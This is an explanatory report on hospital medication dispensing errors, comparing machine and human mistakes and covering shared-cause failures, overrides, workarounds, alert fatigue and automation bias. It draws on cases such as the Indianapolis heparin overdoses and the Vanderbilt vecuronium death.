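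The registry is more useful for showing where the errors began. In 109 of the 268 cases, the error occurred while pharmacy staff were entering or sending the prescription data, and in 54 it occurred while the bags were being filled. The trigger was often a change in the patient's drugs or a move into or out of hospital. Staff then sometimes had to open finished bags and change the contents by hand, and in ten cases they forgot to remove a tablet that the patient no longer needed. These categories are approximate, because the two researchers who sorted the reports initially agreed on the stage at which the error occurred in only 44% of community pharmacy cases and 29% of hospital cases.

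An earlier study of the same registry supports the emphasis on data entry. ECRI's *IT-Related Medication Incidents* reports that the study linked 668 of 4,161 incidents to information technology, and that most of the hospital cases arose while someone was entering an order on a computer. In Pennsylvania, staff named health IT as a factor in 889 medication error reports in the first half of 2016. *Perceptual Gaps Between Clinicians and Technologists on Health Information Technology-Related Errors in Hospitals* notes that the most common results were missed, wrong and extra doses.

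Ward cabinets also introduce new errors. *Implementation of an Automated Dispensing Cabinet System and Its Impact on Drug Administration* describes four errors on the one unit where dispensing errors rose after cabinets arrived. Two to four kinds of bottled drug shared a compartment, so the nurse could not tell which one to take just by opening it. The screen also showed "2 bottles per day" above the instruction to take out one bottle, and a nurse who read only the top line could take two.

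Some pharmacy robots store part-used packs. Staff stick a new barcode on each opened pack and record how many tablets are left. If they record the wrong number, the robot will later supply the wrong quantity. Over four days in January 2023, observers in a British hospital dispensary found near misses in 4.9% of split packs and 3.1% of original packs, although chance could explain the difference.

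The table brings these types together.

| Error | How it happens | What is known about its severity |
|---|---|---|
| **Human slips** | | |
| Similar name | Someone reads or picks Nolvadex for Norvasc | Often dangerous; wrong drugs were the largest group of potentially harmful errors in Boston |
| Wrong strength or form | Someone takes the 50 mg tablet for the 25 mg one, or the short-acting version | Often dangerous, but the products on the shelf limit the size of the mistake |
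| Miscount | Someone loses count of tablets | Usually minor; the Boston rules treated most as harmless |
| **Machine-linked errors** | | |
| Wrong refill | Someone loads a drug into another drug's compartment | As dangerous as any drug mix-up, and it can recur with each dose taken |
| Wrong order data | Someone enters a wrong dose or leaves an old order running, and the machine carries it out | Ranges from harmless to the San Francisco overdose |
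| Missing or extra tablets | A tablet falls into the wrong bag, or staff fail to update a finished bag | Mostly mild in the Dutch reports, though it depends on the drug |
| Split packs | The recorded quantity does not match the opened pack | Mostly wrong quantities and label errors, which are usually minor |

Most of the machine-linked errors start with a person. In *Automated dispensers need personal attention* (2000), Hedy Cohen of ISMP said of cabinets that "it's a human being that's stocking these little drawers". The errors that begin inside the machine, such as broken or misplaced tablets, are probably the mildest on the list, and they are rare. Cheung and colleagues cite a six-month study of bag-filling robots that found dose errors in 7 to 10 of every 100,000 doses.

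Whether machine errors are more or less severe than human ones depends on whether a wrong refill or a wrong order counts as the machine's error. The robots in these studies made fewer errors than people, and mostly mild ones, if only mechanical faults count. Counting every mistake that a machine carried out would add some of the worst cases on record.

### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers have not yet settled whether machine errors are more or less severe than human ones. In *Prevalence, types and severity of medication errors*, a plan for a review of the subject, Yusuff, Mustafa and colleagues (2021) describe the evidence on automation-related errors as relatively modest and mostly limited to one stage of the process or one group of patients. *Automation of in-hospital pharmacy dispensing*, a review of 48 papers, calls for larger studies that measure outcomes that matter to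 patients.

A fair test would give people and machines the same drugs to dispense. Otherwise, a robot that handles only boxed tablets will look safer than staff left with the heparin bags. Inspectors would check every dose in the same way before it left the pharmacy, so that the severity grade did not depend on whether a nurse noticed the mistake. The doctors grading the errors would not know whether a person or a machine had filled the order, a precaution used in the Valenciennes study's comparison of its two systems. The results would include both the number of distinct mistakes and the number of wrong doses, and would list expired drugs and wrong quantities separately.

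The test would also need to include faulty orders, which a count of dispensing errors leaves out. Researchers could plant absurd orders among real ones, stop the resulting doses before they reached a ward, and record how often technicians and machines each flagged the planted orders.

Sample size would be the hardest requirement to meet, because judging severity takes many errors and good machines make few. Suppose that 23.5% of human errors are dangerous, as in Boston, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a share twice as high for a robot. They would need about 65 errors from humans and 65 from the robot. At the Toulouse robot's error rate, collecting that many would take nearly 80,000 doses.

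Life-threatening errors are far rarer, making up about 0.2% of the errors that Boston's pharmacists missed. To detect a share ten times as high among a robot's errors, researchers would need about 560 errors from each side. They would have to inspect some 660,000 robot doses to find that many, more than two and a half times as many as the Boston team inspected in its five months after the barcodes arrived. If the robot's error rate were half as high, they would need twice as many doses.

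## Whether one mistake reaches many patients

Those calculations treat each wrong dose as a separate mistake. This is reasonable when a technician picks a 50 mg metoprolol tablet instead of a 25 mg one, because the slip affects only one order. But if the technician fills the cabinet's 25 mg drawer with 50 mg tablets, every nurse who uses that drawer gets the wrong strength until someone notices or the drawer is empty.

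A fault's reach is the number of patients, records or systems it affects before someone stops it. Suppose each nurse who opens the drawer has the same chance, d, of noticing the wrong tablets, and the drawer never runs out. The average number of wrong doses that patients receive before a nurse notices is then

(1 − d) ÷ d

Patients receive one wrong dose on average if nurses notice half the time, and nine if nurses notice one time in ten. With a single misplaced tablet, the same drop would raise the average only from 0.5 wrong doses to 0.9, so weak checking leads to much more harm when the fault repeats.

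Repetition also makes a clean record less reassuring. If 10,000 doses are dispensed without a wrong drug, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at about one in 3,300 doses. But if those doses came from 200 refills, there were only 200 chances to fill a drawer wrongly, and up to 1.5% of refills could still be faulty.

### The Indianapolis heparin overdoses

Nurses in the newborn intensive care unit at Methodist Hospital in Indianapolis flushed babies' intravenous lines with a very weak solution of the blood thinner heparin. In September 2006, a pharmacy technician refilled the unit's cabinet with vials that were a thousand times too strong, at 10,000 units per mL instead of 10. According to *Preemie deaths prompt special heparin caution* (2006), the technician was experienced, and five nurses gave the adult-strength heparin to six infants, three of whom died.

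*Let's Stop the Bleeding* (2006), an article on heparin errors in Pennsylvania's patient safety bulletin, notes that the two vials looked very similar. However, Fox News' *Indiana infant overdose reveals hospital error* reports that the labels on the wrong vials said "heparin" instead of "hep-lock" and were dark blue instead of baby blue. Each nurse had a separate chance to notice this, but all of them had gone to the drawer where the weak solution belonged, so they expected to find it there.

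If each nurse had independently had a 50% chance of catching the error, it would have reached six infants in a row in only one of 64 such refills. Nurses may still catch most wrong refills, because cases where the first nurse notices don't make the national news. *Let's Stop the Bleeding* describes a similar case in which a technician stocked a cabinet with heparin ten times too strong. One patient received 20,000 units instead of 2,000, but the nurse quickly noticed, and an antidote, protamine, prevented any harm.

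A mix-up can also spread beyond one cabinet. Staff at one Pennsylvania hospital found eight vials of magnesium sulfate in the heparin drawer of one cabinet and six more in the heparin drawer of another. A single mistake in the pharmacy probably put them in both. At another hospital, staff treating a 69-year-old woman for unexplained bleeding discovered that a cabinet held strong heparin alongside the weak flush. The hospital immediately checked every cabinet in the building.

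Methodist had improved its medication safety system in 2001, after two children received overdoses. Drug Topics' *Heparin overdoses bring changes* reports that the hospital changed its policies again after the deaths. It quotes a US Pharmacopeia patient safety official who said the case showed the need for barcodes and second checks. A scan would probably have caught this error, because the strong and weak vials are separate products with different barcodes. Scanning would not have helped if the barcode had been wrong.

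### Why a scan approves a mislabelled drug

A drug's barcode holds only a number, which the software uses to look up the drug and strength. If a pharmacy puts the barcode for drug A on a packet of drug B, a nurse with an order for drug A will scan the packet and see a match.

Hospitals run this risk whenever they print their own barcode labels, as the Boston pharmacy did. A technician who picks up the wrong roll of labels can mislabel a whole batch of packets.

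The 2008 article in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory cites a review of errors that hospitals reported to MEDMARX, a US database, between June and August 2006. Mislabelling was the most common cause of errors connected with bedside scanning. In 65 of the 128 labelling errors (51%), someone had attached one product's barcode to a different product. In another 29, the barcode was on the wrong strength of the right drug. In all 94 of these cases, almost three-quarters of the labelling errors, the scanner would have shown a product or strength that was not in the packet. The reports were voluntary, and the advisory does not give the number of doses that each wrong label affected.

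A wrong entry in the patient's record can defeat the scan in the same way. A doctor in Pennsylvania ordered Lamictal, the epilepsy drug lamotrigine, but the pharmacy entered it as lamivudine, an HIV drug. A nurse confirmed the entry. The cabinet and the bedside scanner then accepted the wrong drug because they compared it with the faulty entry. A doctor eventually noticed the error while reading through the patient's medication list.

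### Checks that share a fault

In shared-cause failures like these, one underlying fault causes several errors or makes several checks fail. The product rule doesn't apply to them because it assumes that the checks are independent.

In Cina's study, pharmacists missed about 20% of filling errors, and in Leape's, the staff who came after missed about 67% of dispensing errors. If the two checks are independent, the share of errors that gets past both is

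0.20 × 0.67 = 0.134, or about 13%

If the label is wrong and everyone relies on it, both miss rates rise towards 100%, and so does their product. They may not reach 100%, since a pharmacist or nurse might recognize the tablet.

The table covers 1,000 hypothetical wrong doses. In 900 of them, a technician picked the wrong drug, but its label correctly identified it. In the other 100, the label was wrong. The example is simplified so that nobody recognizes a mislabelled drug by sight.

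| Check | Wrong pick: share missed | Errors left | Wrong label: share missed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | – | 900 | – | 100 |
| Pharmacist | 20% | 180 | 100% | 100 |
| Ward staff | 67% | 121 | 100% | 100 |
| Bedside scan | 10% | 12 | 100% | 100 |

If a hospital measured its miss rates on ordinary wrong picks and applied them to all 1,000 errors, it would expect 134 to get past the pharmacist and ward staff, but 221 would. It would expect 13 to get past the scan as well, but 112 would, more than eight times as many. The prediction gets worse with each additional check that relies on the label.

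The scan is still worth having, because it halves the number of wrong doses. But mislabelled drugs make up 10% of the original errors and 89% of those that reach patients. This supports part of the second view, since the errors that get past good checks are disproportionately the ones that can repeat across a whole batch. Scanning the same label again would not catch a mislabelled drug, but comparing the tablets with a reference picture could, because that check does not depend on the label.

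### A faulty record shared between hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital system had a shared-cause failure on a far larger scale. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) describes how it happened. Five VA sites had adopted a new electronic record system from Oracle Health, while 166 medical centers still used the old one. When a patient from a site on the new system went to a hospital still on the old one, that hospital's software looked up the patient's drugs in a shared database. It warned the doctor if a new prescription clashed with one of those drugs or with an allergy, or duplicated something the patient already took.

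The database identified each drug by a unique number. When the VA's central mail-order pharmacy processed two or more prescriptions together, a coding error by Oracle Health attached the wrong numbers to some of them. The patients received the right medicines, so nobody who opened a package would have noticed the error. But the older hospitals' software was checking new prescriptions against the wrong drugs.

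The error began in October 2020, when the first site switched systems, and lasted until the spring of 2023. On March 31, 2023, a doctor at an older hospital saw an interaction warning for two drugs that do not interact, and staff found the cause the same day. The fault could also suppress real warnings, and a missing warning leaves nothing on the screen to investigate. That may be one reason the fault went unnoticed for 29 months. The original tests had confirmed that data traveled from the new system to the database, but not that it was still correct when an older hospital used it.

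Oracle Health corrected the code within a week, but the wrong numbers already in the database remained. They affected about 120,000 patients, of whom about 67,000 had also received prescriptions at older hospitals. The VA did not know whether any of these patients had been harmed.

The investigation also found other faults in the same connection, including missing prescriptions and missing allergy warnings. The VA could not determine which patients these faults had affected, so it classed all of the about 250,000 people with a drug or an allergy on record at sites using the new system as at risk. That figure is an upper limit on the number exposed, and many of those patients may have had accurate records.

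The inspectors describe one patient whose care the bad data affected, a veteran with a brain injury who needed daily prednisone to replace a hormone. In spring 2023 the veteran entered a treatment program at an older hospital, where the latest prednisone prescription did not appear in the main record. Staff concluded that the treatment had ended and did not order the drug. On the fifth day the veteran became withdrawn, then angry, and felt faint. The veteran still managed to explain the problem and found the prescription on a phone. An emergency room supplied the drug, and the veteran returned that evening. This would probably be category E on the NCC MERP index.

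Nobody had looked systematically for serious injuries from the fault, so a single known mild case among so many patients is weak evidence that it was much less serious than the Indianapolis refill. If it seriously injured just one in 11,000 of the 67,000 patients who had prescriptions at older hospitals, it injured six people, as many as received the wrong heparin in Indianapolis.

### The outage of July 2024

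A fault can also stop machines. On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Kramer and Fu (2024) explain in *Promoting the Resilience of Health Care Information Systems* that the company sent the update to all customers at once instead of in stages. Crashed computers could not receive the repair automatically, so staff had to go to each one, and some climbed ladders to reach computers in ceilings.

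*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. The affected digital services included 321 that recovered within six hours and 43 that were down for more than 48 hours. The researchers scanned hospital systems over the internet, which does not show how many medication dispensing machines stopped, but at least some did. Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New England, said one of the outage's main effects was on access to these machines at several hospitals.

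At Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, staff had to repair more than 50,000 workstations and 5,500 servers. *How Penn Medicine teams stepped up when computers went down* (Sashin, 2024) describes nurses filling in paper drug orders and faxing them to the pharmacy, although most of the nurses and junior doctors on one unit had never worked on paper. Most key systems were running again by evening.

ECU Health, a nine-hospital group in North Carolina, recorded 8,647 crashes, and its staff repaired 729 devices by hand. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025), the electronic record kept running, partly because the update arrived at night, when the hospitals were using only some of their servers. Nurses could also keep giving drugs with the help of recently issued hospital cell phones, many of which the update did not affect.

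The outage reached far more machines than any wrong refill could, but staff learned of it quickly. ECU Health received its first reports 81 minutes after the release, whereas the VA's fault went undetected for 29 months. A locked cabinet also fails obviously, as Bainbridge recommended, so the nurse knows to get the drug elsewhere. The main danger is delay, for example when a patient needs an emergency drug that is locked inside. The number of patients harmed by the outage is unknown. The Penn and ECU accounts come from the hospitals themselves and emphasize how well staff coped, and Kramer and Fu expect the harm to be difficult to quantify.

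### Batch errors by people

People can also cause repeated errors. The Indianapolis overdoses began with a person, and a technician who put the wrong box on an open ward shelf could have caused the same harm. A pharmacist who mixes a batch of syringes by hand can repeat one wrong measurement in all of them.

In 2008 a pharmacy error at Christus Spohn Hospital South in Corpus Christi, Texas, led to more heparin overdoses in infants. An early report, the Los Angeles Times' *More heparin overdoses, this time in Texas* (2008), lists at least 17 infants affected and at least one death, whose cause was not yet clear. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Managing Anticoagulation* (2010) lists at least 14 infants and attributes two deaths to the overdoses. By either count, the error reached more than twice as many babies as the cabinet refill error in Indianapolis.

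A confusing screen can also lead many people to make the same mistake separately. At the VA's site in Columbus, Ohio, the screen for reviewing a patient's medicines had a button marked "complete". Nurses thought it meant that they had finished the review, but it cancelled the order without notifying the doctor. They cancelled more than 1,000 orders for nearly 550 patients this way.

Conversely, a fault in a highly centralized system may affect only one patient. In Finland, four packing units supply about 120,000 people with machine-packed bags of medicine, ordered through 586 pharmacies. *Lessons learned from the safety investigation of an omitted dose-dispensed medicine* (Tiirinki and Vuorio, 2026) describes the nearly year-long investigation by the country's Safety Investigation Authority into one patient's missing medicine. Someone had paused the patient's existing medicines in the computer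 system, which showed them in a long vertical list that did not make clear which ones were on hold. The order then went to the packing unit without one of the medicines.

The fault was in one patient's order, so it could not affect anyone else, although the drug would have been missing from every one of that patient's bags until somebody corrected the order. A wrong drug in one of the packing machine's containers could have affected many more people. Each unit serves about 30,000 people on average, so if one in 50 of them took the drug that belonged in that container, the mistake could have reached 600. A fault in a centralized machine can therefore reach many patients, but only if it enters at a point they share.

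The unclear list could still mislead staff at any other pharmacy that uses it. Pharmacists the investigators surveyed considered changes to a patient's medicines among the riskiest moments, which agrees with the Dutch reports on the same kind of bags. The investigators recommended that the health ministry examine the limits of the current information systems and make it easier for pharmacies and regional health services to share error reports. Otherwise, each pharmacy might see one odd omission and never learn that others had seen the same.

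### Tracing and recall

The strongest argument for central records is that they can show whom a repeated fault affected. When the Columbus hospital learned about the "complete" button, it searched its records for the cancelled orders and identified the patients. After a Pennsylvania nurse found hydromorphone in a morphine drawer, the pharmacy could narrow the possible victims to two. A hospital that kept morphine on an open shelf, with no record of who took what, might have had to consider every patient on the ward who had received morphine.

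A central fault can also be quicker to fix. Oracle Health's patch corrected all new mail-order prescriptions at once. But the "complete" button was still active in August 2023, seven months after staff reported it, because the VA had to test whether removing it would disrupt other work. Meanwhile, the hospital had to rely on retraining nurses and watching for further cancellations.

These advantages depend on the quality of the records and on whether anyone uses them. The VA could identify the patients with wrong drug numbers but not those affected by the other faults, because the records it needed to search were unreliable. Its pharmacy council also withdrew a request for Oracle Health to resend the corrected data and decided to let the faulty prescriptions expire. Until then, doctors at the older hospitals were supposed to check these patients' drugs by hand, and nobody monitored whether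 they did. The VA Office of Inspector General did not close its recommendation to notify the affected patients until November 2024, 19 months after staff found the fault.

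## Whether people catch machine errors or bypass the checks

The VA's fallback was for doctors to check patients' drugs by hand. Hospital pharmacies often rely on people in this way to catch machines' mistakes. They also use machines to catch mistakes by staff, who can usually dismiss a warning or bypass a check. In 2017 both kinds of safeguard failed within about half an hour at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee.

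### The Vanderbilt death

Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient with bleeding in the brain, was due for a scan on December 26. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her, so a doctor ordered the sedative Versed. According to the hospital computer records cited in the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), a federal inspection report, the order reached the cabinet system at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later.

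According to Patient Safety Solutions, the scanning staff asked intensive care to send a nurse because their own nurses could not monitor the patient. RaDonda Vaught, an experienced nurse who was also training a new colleague, went to the intensive care unit's cabinet and typed "VE" for Versed. The cabinet listed drugs by generic name, in this case midazolam, so Versed did not appear. KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that she then used an override, which gave her access to many more drugs, and typed "VE" again. This time the cabinet showed vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing.

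Vaught later recalled that as she typed, she was talking to the trainee about their next task. She chose the first drug on the list and took it out at 2:59. After injecting it, she left for the emergency department, and nobody monitored Murphey. At 3:29 staff called a rapid response team. They restored Murphey's pulse, but she died, which makes this a category I error on the NCC MERP index.

At least ten barriers could have stopped the error or limited the harm. The table combines the inspectors' findings with ISMP's list of system failures in ECRI's *Criminalization of human error and a guilty verdict*. The point about powder and liquid comes from the Associated Press's *Records: Nurse in fatal drug-swap made at least 10 mistakes*.

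| Barrier | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist review | A pharmacist approved Versed, but the override released vecuronium without a review | Bypassed |
| Search by brand name | "VE" did not bring up Versed | Absent |
| Minimum search length | Two letters were enough to bring up vecuronium | Absent |
| Override warning | A red box on the screen said that overrides were for urgent orders | Dismissed |
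| Separate storage | The cabinet held vecuronium outside a sealed box or emergency kit | Absent |
| Warning on the cap | The cap read "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT" | Missed |
| Name on the vial | Vaught read the mixing instructions but did not recheck the name | Missed |
| Form of the drug | Vecuronium is a powder that needs mixing, while Versed is a liquid | Missed |
| Bedside scan | Radiology did not yet have barcode scanning | Absent |
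| Monitoring | Nobody watched the patient, and hospital policy gave no guidance on monitoring after high-risk drugs | Absent |

The on-screen warning, the cap, the name and the powder all depended on the attention of one distracted nurse, so they were not independent checks. Someone who already believes she is holding Versed is likely to overlook all the signs that it is a different drug.

The override also saved no time, because the pharmacist had approved Versed ten minutes before Vaught took out the vecuronium. The patient was not in an emergency, and a search for "midazolam" would probably have found the right drug. The hospital's medication safety officer testified at the trial about technical problems with the cabinets, according to the University of Florida (2022). Such problems could make an override seem like a normal way to deal with a missing order.

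Prosecutors based the reckless homicide charge largely on the override. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Vaught of that charge but convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, as Patient Safety Solutions reports. She received three years' probation. ISMP had argued in *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* that the same error could happen anywhere, because many hospitals have the same weaknesses.

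### How staff use overrides

Grissinger (2015), in *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology*, analyzed 583 error reports that Pennsylvania hospitals filed in 2013 and 2014. Cabinets accounted for 77% of them, computerized ordering for 8.2% and bedside scanning for 7.5%. In 26.4% of the reports, at least one drug was on ISMP's list of high-alert medications, which are especially dangerous when used in error.

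Intensive care units and emergency departments, where staff have the most reason to hurry, made up less than a quarter of the locations. The most common cabinet error was taking a drug that nobody had ordered for the patient. In one case, a nurse misread the number 2 in a comment about warfarin, a blood thinner, as an order for 2 mg. Pharmacy staff found the mistake the next day when they reviewed the list of overrides.

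More than three-quarters of the errors in the Pennsylvania reports reached the patient, but only two (0.3%) caused harm. That low figure does not show that overrides are safe, because the analysis covered only errors that hospitals reported, and serious cases can go unreported. Federal inspectors went to Vanderbilt in response to a complaint, ten months after the death, and found that the hospital had not ensured that doctors followed the rules for reporting unexpected deaths. The Pennsylvania reports also cannot show how often overrides help, because Grissinger excluded overrides that an emergency justified.

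Other studies examine overrides rather than errors. Grissinger cites one by Kester and colleagues in which 11.7% of 470 overrides did not match the written order. *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides* (Paterson, Manning and Schmidt, 2022) reports that staff in a children's emergency department often made avoidable overrides when there was no emergency. *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe* (Taylor, 2023) reports that ISMP also found that staff too often treat an override as a routine step.

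### Workarounds

A workaround, an unofficial way around a check, can be harder to detect than an override because the computer may record the check as completed. One Pennsylvania nurse scanned the label on a bag instead of the drug inside it, then dismissed a warning that the drug was for another patient. The patient got the right drug and dose only because the two patients had the same order.

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), by Koppel and colleagues, is the best-known study of the subject and examined bedside scanning at five hospitals. Grissinger reports that nurses overrode alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications, which could lead to errors in the drug, dose, time or formulation. Scanning systems allow overrides because some barcodes are missing or damaged, some wristbands won't scan and some patients need a drug immediately. A nurse with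 an unreadable label has to bypass the scanner, so better labels may prevent more workarounds than stricter rules would.

In a more recent observational study summarized by PSNet, researchers watched 277 operations in which staff gave 3,671 doses. They found an error or a drug injury in 193 doses (5.3%). Labeling mistakes were the most common error and happened when staff did not use the labeling system, either because the room didn't have it or because they had worked around it. The summary combines both situations in one figure, although the first calls for new equipment and the second for finding out why staff avoid the system.

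Workarounds can also make a recall harder. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Pharmacy Automated Dispensing Cabinets Need Improved Monitoring* (2025) looked at cabinets in clinics where staff can take drugs without a pharmacist's review. Staff could enter "Floor Stock" or, on some cabinets, "John Doe" instead of a patient's name. The inspectors estimate that hospitals could not fully account for 46% of 23,500 such withdrawals of high-risk drugs in one year. Their concern was theft and waste, but the missing names would also make it hard to find patients after a wrong refill.

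### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after seeing too many that don't matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) reports that doctors and other staff dismiss more than 90% of drug interaction warnings.

Doctors may dismiss many warnings for good reason. In one study that Grissinger cites, doctors in primary care overrode 89.4% of warnings about severe interactions. In another, reviewers judged 68.2% of such overrides appropriate. If both rates applied to the same 100 warnings, doctors would dismiss about 61 rightly and 28 wrongly and would act on 11. This estimate is rough because the studies covered different doctors and warnings. On this estimate, doctors who obeyed every alert would change about 61 prescriptions that were fine, so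 a hospital can't fix the problem by telling them to do that.

Even an appropriate override can leave a patient unprotected. In the second study, doctors sometimes overrode a warning by promising to monitor the patient as recommended. They carried out that monitoring in only 35.5% of the cases where reviewers had judged the override appropriate.

A second person does not always help, because both may be used to ignoring the same alerts. In 13 of the 70 Pennsylvania reports about ordering software, the prescriber and the pharmacist both overrode the same type of alert, as happened in San Francisco. In another case, a pharmacist typed a patient's weight into the dose field for heparin and overrode the resulting dose warning. The infusion pump also raised an alert, so the nurse programmed it by hand. The patient received 5,476 units in an hour instead of 962. Both machines had detected the nearly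 sixfold overdose, but neither had a hard stop that prevented it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that it can lead people to follow bad advice or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. Alert fatigue instead leads people to ignore correct warnings. A hospital that reduces alert fatigue by making its alerts more accurate may increase automation bias, because staff have more reason to trust the alerts.

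Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, tested how 30 US pharmacists, six of whom worked in hospitals, used AI advice. Each pharmacist compared photographs of pills with a reference picture and decided whether to accept or reject them, 100 times with AI help and 100 times without.

Half of the pharmacists saw the AI's verdict as check marks for the pill's imprint, color, shape and score line. The others also saw a chart of the probabilities from 50 predictions, which showed how sure the AI was. The researchers chose images that lowered the AI's accuracy from about 98.5% to 79% so that pharmacists would see enough mistakes. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

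| Situation | No AI | Plain verdict | Verdict with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All decisions | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing pharmacists the AI's uncertainty protects them against bad advice to approve a wrong drug. The evidence is very weak. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so each group of 15 made 30 decisions. The rates of 83.3% and 76.7% correspond to 25 and 23 correct decisions, and chance could easily produce a difference of two. The pharmacists who saw the uncertainty were also about seven years younger on average. The results are stronger for the opposite mistake, where the AI wrongly rejected a correct drug and both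 groups did worse than pharmacists without AI.

Showing pharmacists the AI's uncertainty made them more cautious in general, which has a downside. Suppose a pharmacy fills 10,000 prescriptions, 100 of them wrongly, and the AI has its normal accuracy of 98.5%. If pharmacists reacted to good and bad advice at the same rates as in the trial, the results would be as follows.

| Who decides | Wrong drugs approved | Right drugs rejected |
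|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 19 | 535 |
| Pharmacist with plain verdict | 8 | 106 |
| Pharmacist with uncertainty shown | 4 | 596 |
| AI alone | 1 or 2 | about 150 |

On these assumptions, showing uncertainty would stop about four more wrong drugs than the plain verdict and cause about 490 more unnecessary checks. That may be worthwhile if a recheck takes seconds and a wrong drug could kill. The last row suggests that pharmacists would let through some wrong drugs that the AI had correctly rejected, but that comparison is unfair to the pharmacists because the researchers drew many of the test images from cases the AI had found difficult. The estimate may also overstate how well people working with AI catch errors. Nearly a quarter of the fills in the trial were wrong, and pharmacists who see one wrong fill in a hundred may look less carefully.

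*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were much easier to mislead. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

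One likely reason for the difference is that the pharmacists had a reference picture next to the pills, so they could check the AI's output in seconds. A mammogram comes with no such reference. If this explanation is right, people catch more of a machine's errors when they have evidence that does not come from the machine. The San Francisco nurse had little such evidence beyond her sense that the dose was odd.

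The timing of advice may matter too. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, asked 50 pharmacists to rate their trust in a similar AI from 0 to 100 after each decision. A correct verdict raised trust by about 3 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by about 16. Trust changed most when the AI gave advice only after the pharmacist had made a decision, and only if it disagreed. A system that works this way could therefore lose its users' trust quickly if many of its objections are wrong. The analysis did not cover accuracy, so it does not show which timing catches more errors.

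### The Oregon death

People can also miss an error when no machine has misled them. In December 2014, 65-year-old Loretta Macpherson went to a hospital emergency department in Bend, Oregon, after brain surgery elsewhere. The pharmacy received a doctor's correct order for fosphenytoin, an anti-seizure drug. KSL's *Hospital: Pharmacy error led to patient death* reports that a pharmacy worker filled the intravenous bag with rocuronium, a paralyzing drug like vecuronium. A second worker looked at the vials and the bag but did not catch the mistake.

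The label named the drug the doctor had ordered, so the bag would have passed a bedside scan, as a packet with the wrong barcode does. Just after staff started the infusion, a fire alarm went off and someone closed the door to the patient's room. No one noticed the error for 20 minutes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Deadly medication error in Oregon caused by pharmacy mistake*. Federal inspectors later faulted the hospital for not using a heart monitor, WUSA9 reports, although its chief clinical officer had said monitoring was unnecessary.

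The most direct safeguard would have been to scan each vial before adding its contents to the bag. The scanner would have checked the rocuronium against the order while the drug was still in its barcoded vial. Scanning protects patients only if staff use it when preparing their bags, and PSQH's *Paralyzed by Mistakes* recommends that pharmacies use it for every mixture.

### When an override is worth the risk

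These cases suggest that people catch many errors made by machines and by one another, but not reliably, especially when they are distracted or have only the machine's own output to go on. Staff get used to warnings, believe labels and assume that an earlier check was sound. Still, pharmacists in the trial rejected about four-fifths of the wrong drugs without help, and a similar share even when the AI recommended approval.

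Overrides can be justified when waiting for a drug is more dangerous than skipping a check. After Murphey's death, Vanderbilt took vecuronium off its override list but kept rocuronium, another paralyzing drug. The hospital's working group judged that patients would face more risk if staff could not get a paralyzing drug quickly in an emergency. The VA Office of Inspector General also accepts that staff must sometimes get drugs quickly to prevent harm.

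The choice depends on two probabilities. Let h be the chance that waiting for a review seriously harms the patient, and e the added chance that skipping the review leads to equally serious harm. An override is worthwhile when

h > e

For a patient who cannot breathe and needs a tube, h may be very high. For Murphey it was close to zero, because she was stable and the review was already complete. Banning overrides would therefore lead to deaths in emergencies, while unrestricted access exposes many other patients to a risk without benefiting them.

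Researchers have measured the errors that follow overrides much more often than they have measured the harm that overrides prevent. A nurse who uses an override to get an emergency drug in time has no reason to file an error report, so the Pennsylvania figures cannot settle whether hospitals use overrides too much overall. However, the many cases outside emergency settings suggest that hospitals could safely restrict some overrides.

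### Better override designs

ISMP's rule that nurses type at least five letters of a drug's name dates from 2019. A search for "VERSE" cannot bring up vecuronium. But on a cabinet that lists only generic names, that search would not bring up Versed either, so the nurse would still have to know its generic name, midazolam. The rule also fails when names share their first five letters. "HYDRO", for example, fits both hydrocodone, an opioid, and hydrocortisone, a steroid.

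ISMP now calls the five-letter minimum an "interim strategy". It wants manufacturers to provide smarter, "dynamic" search and use standard drug names. It also recommends that hospitals make staff state the reason for taking certain drugs on override. A nurse who wanted to calm a patient before a scan would probably have noticed something wrong if the cabinet had required her to enter a reason for taking a paralyzing drug. Because extra typing can slow staff down in an emergency, ISMP tells hospitals to test the searches for emergency drugs before they introduce the five-letter minimum. It gives no figures on how much any of these changes reduce errors.

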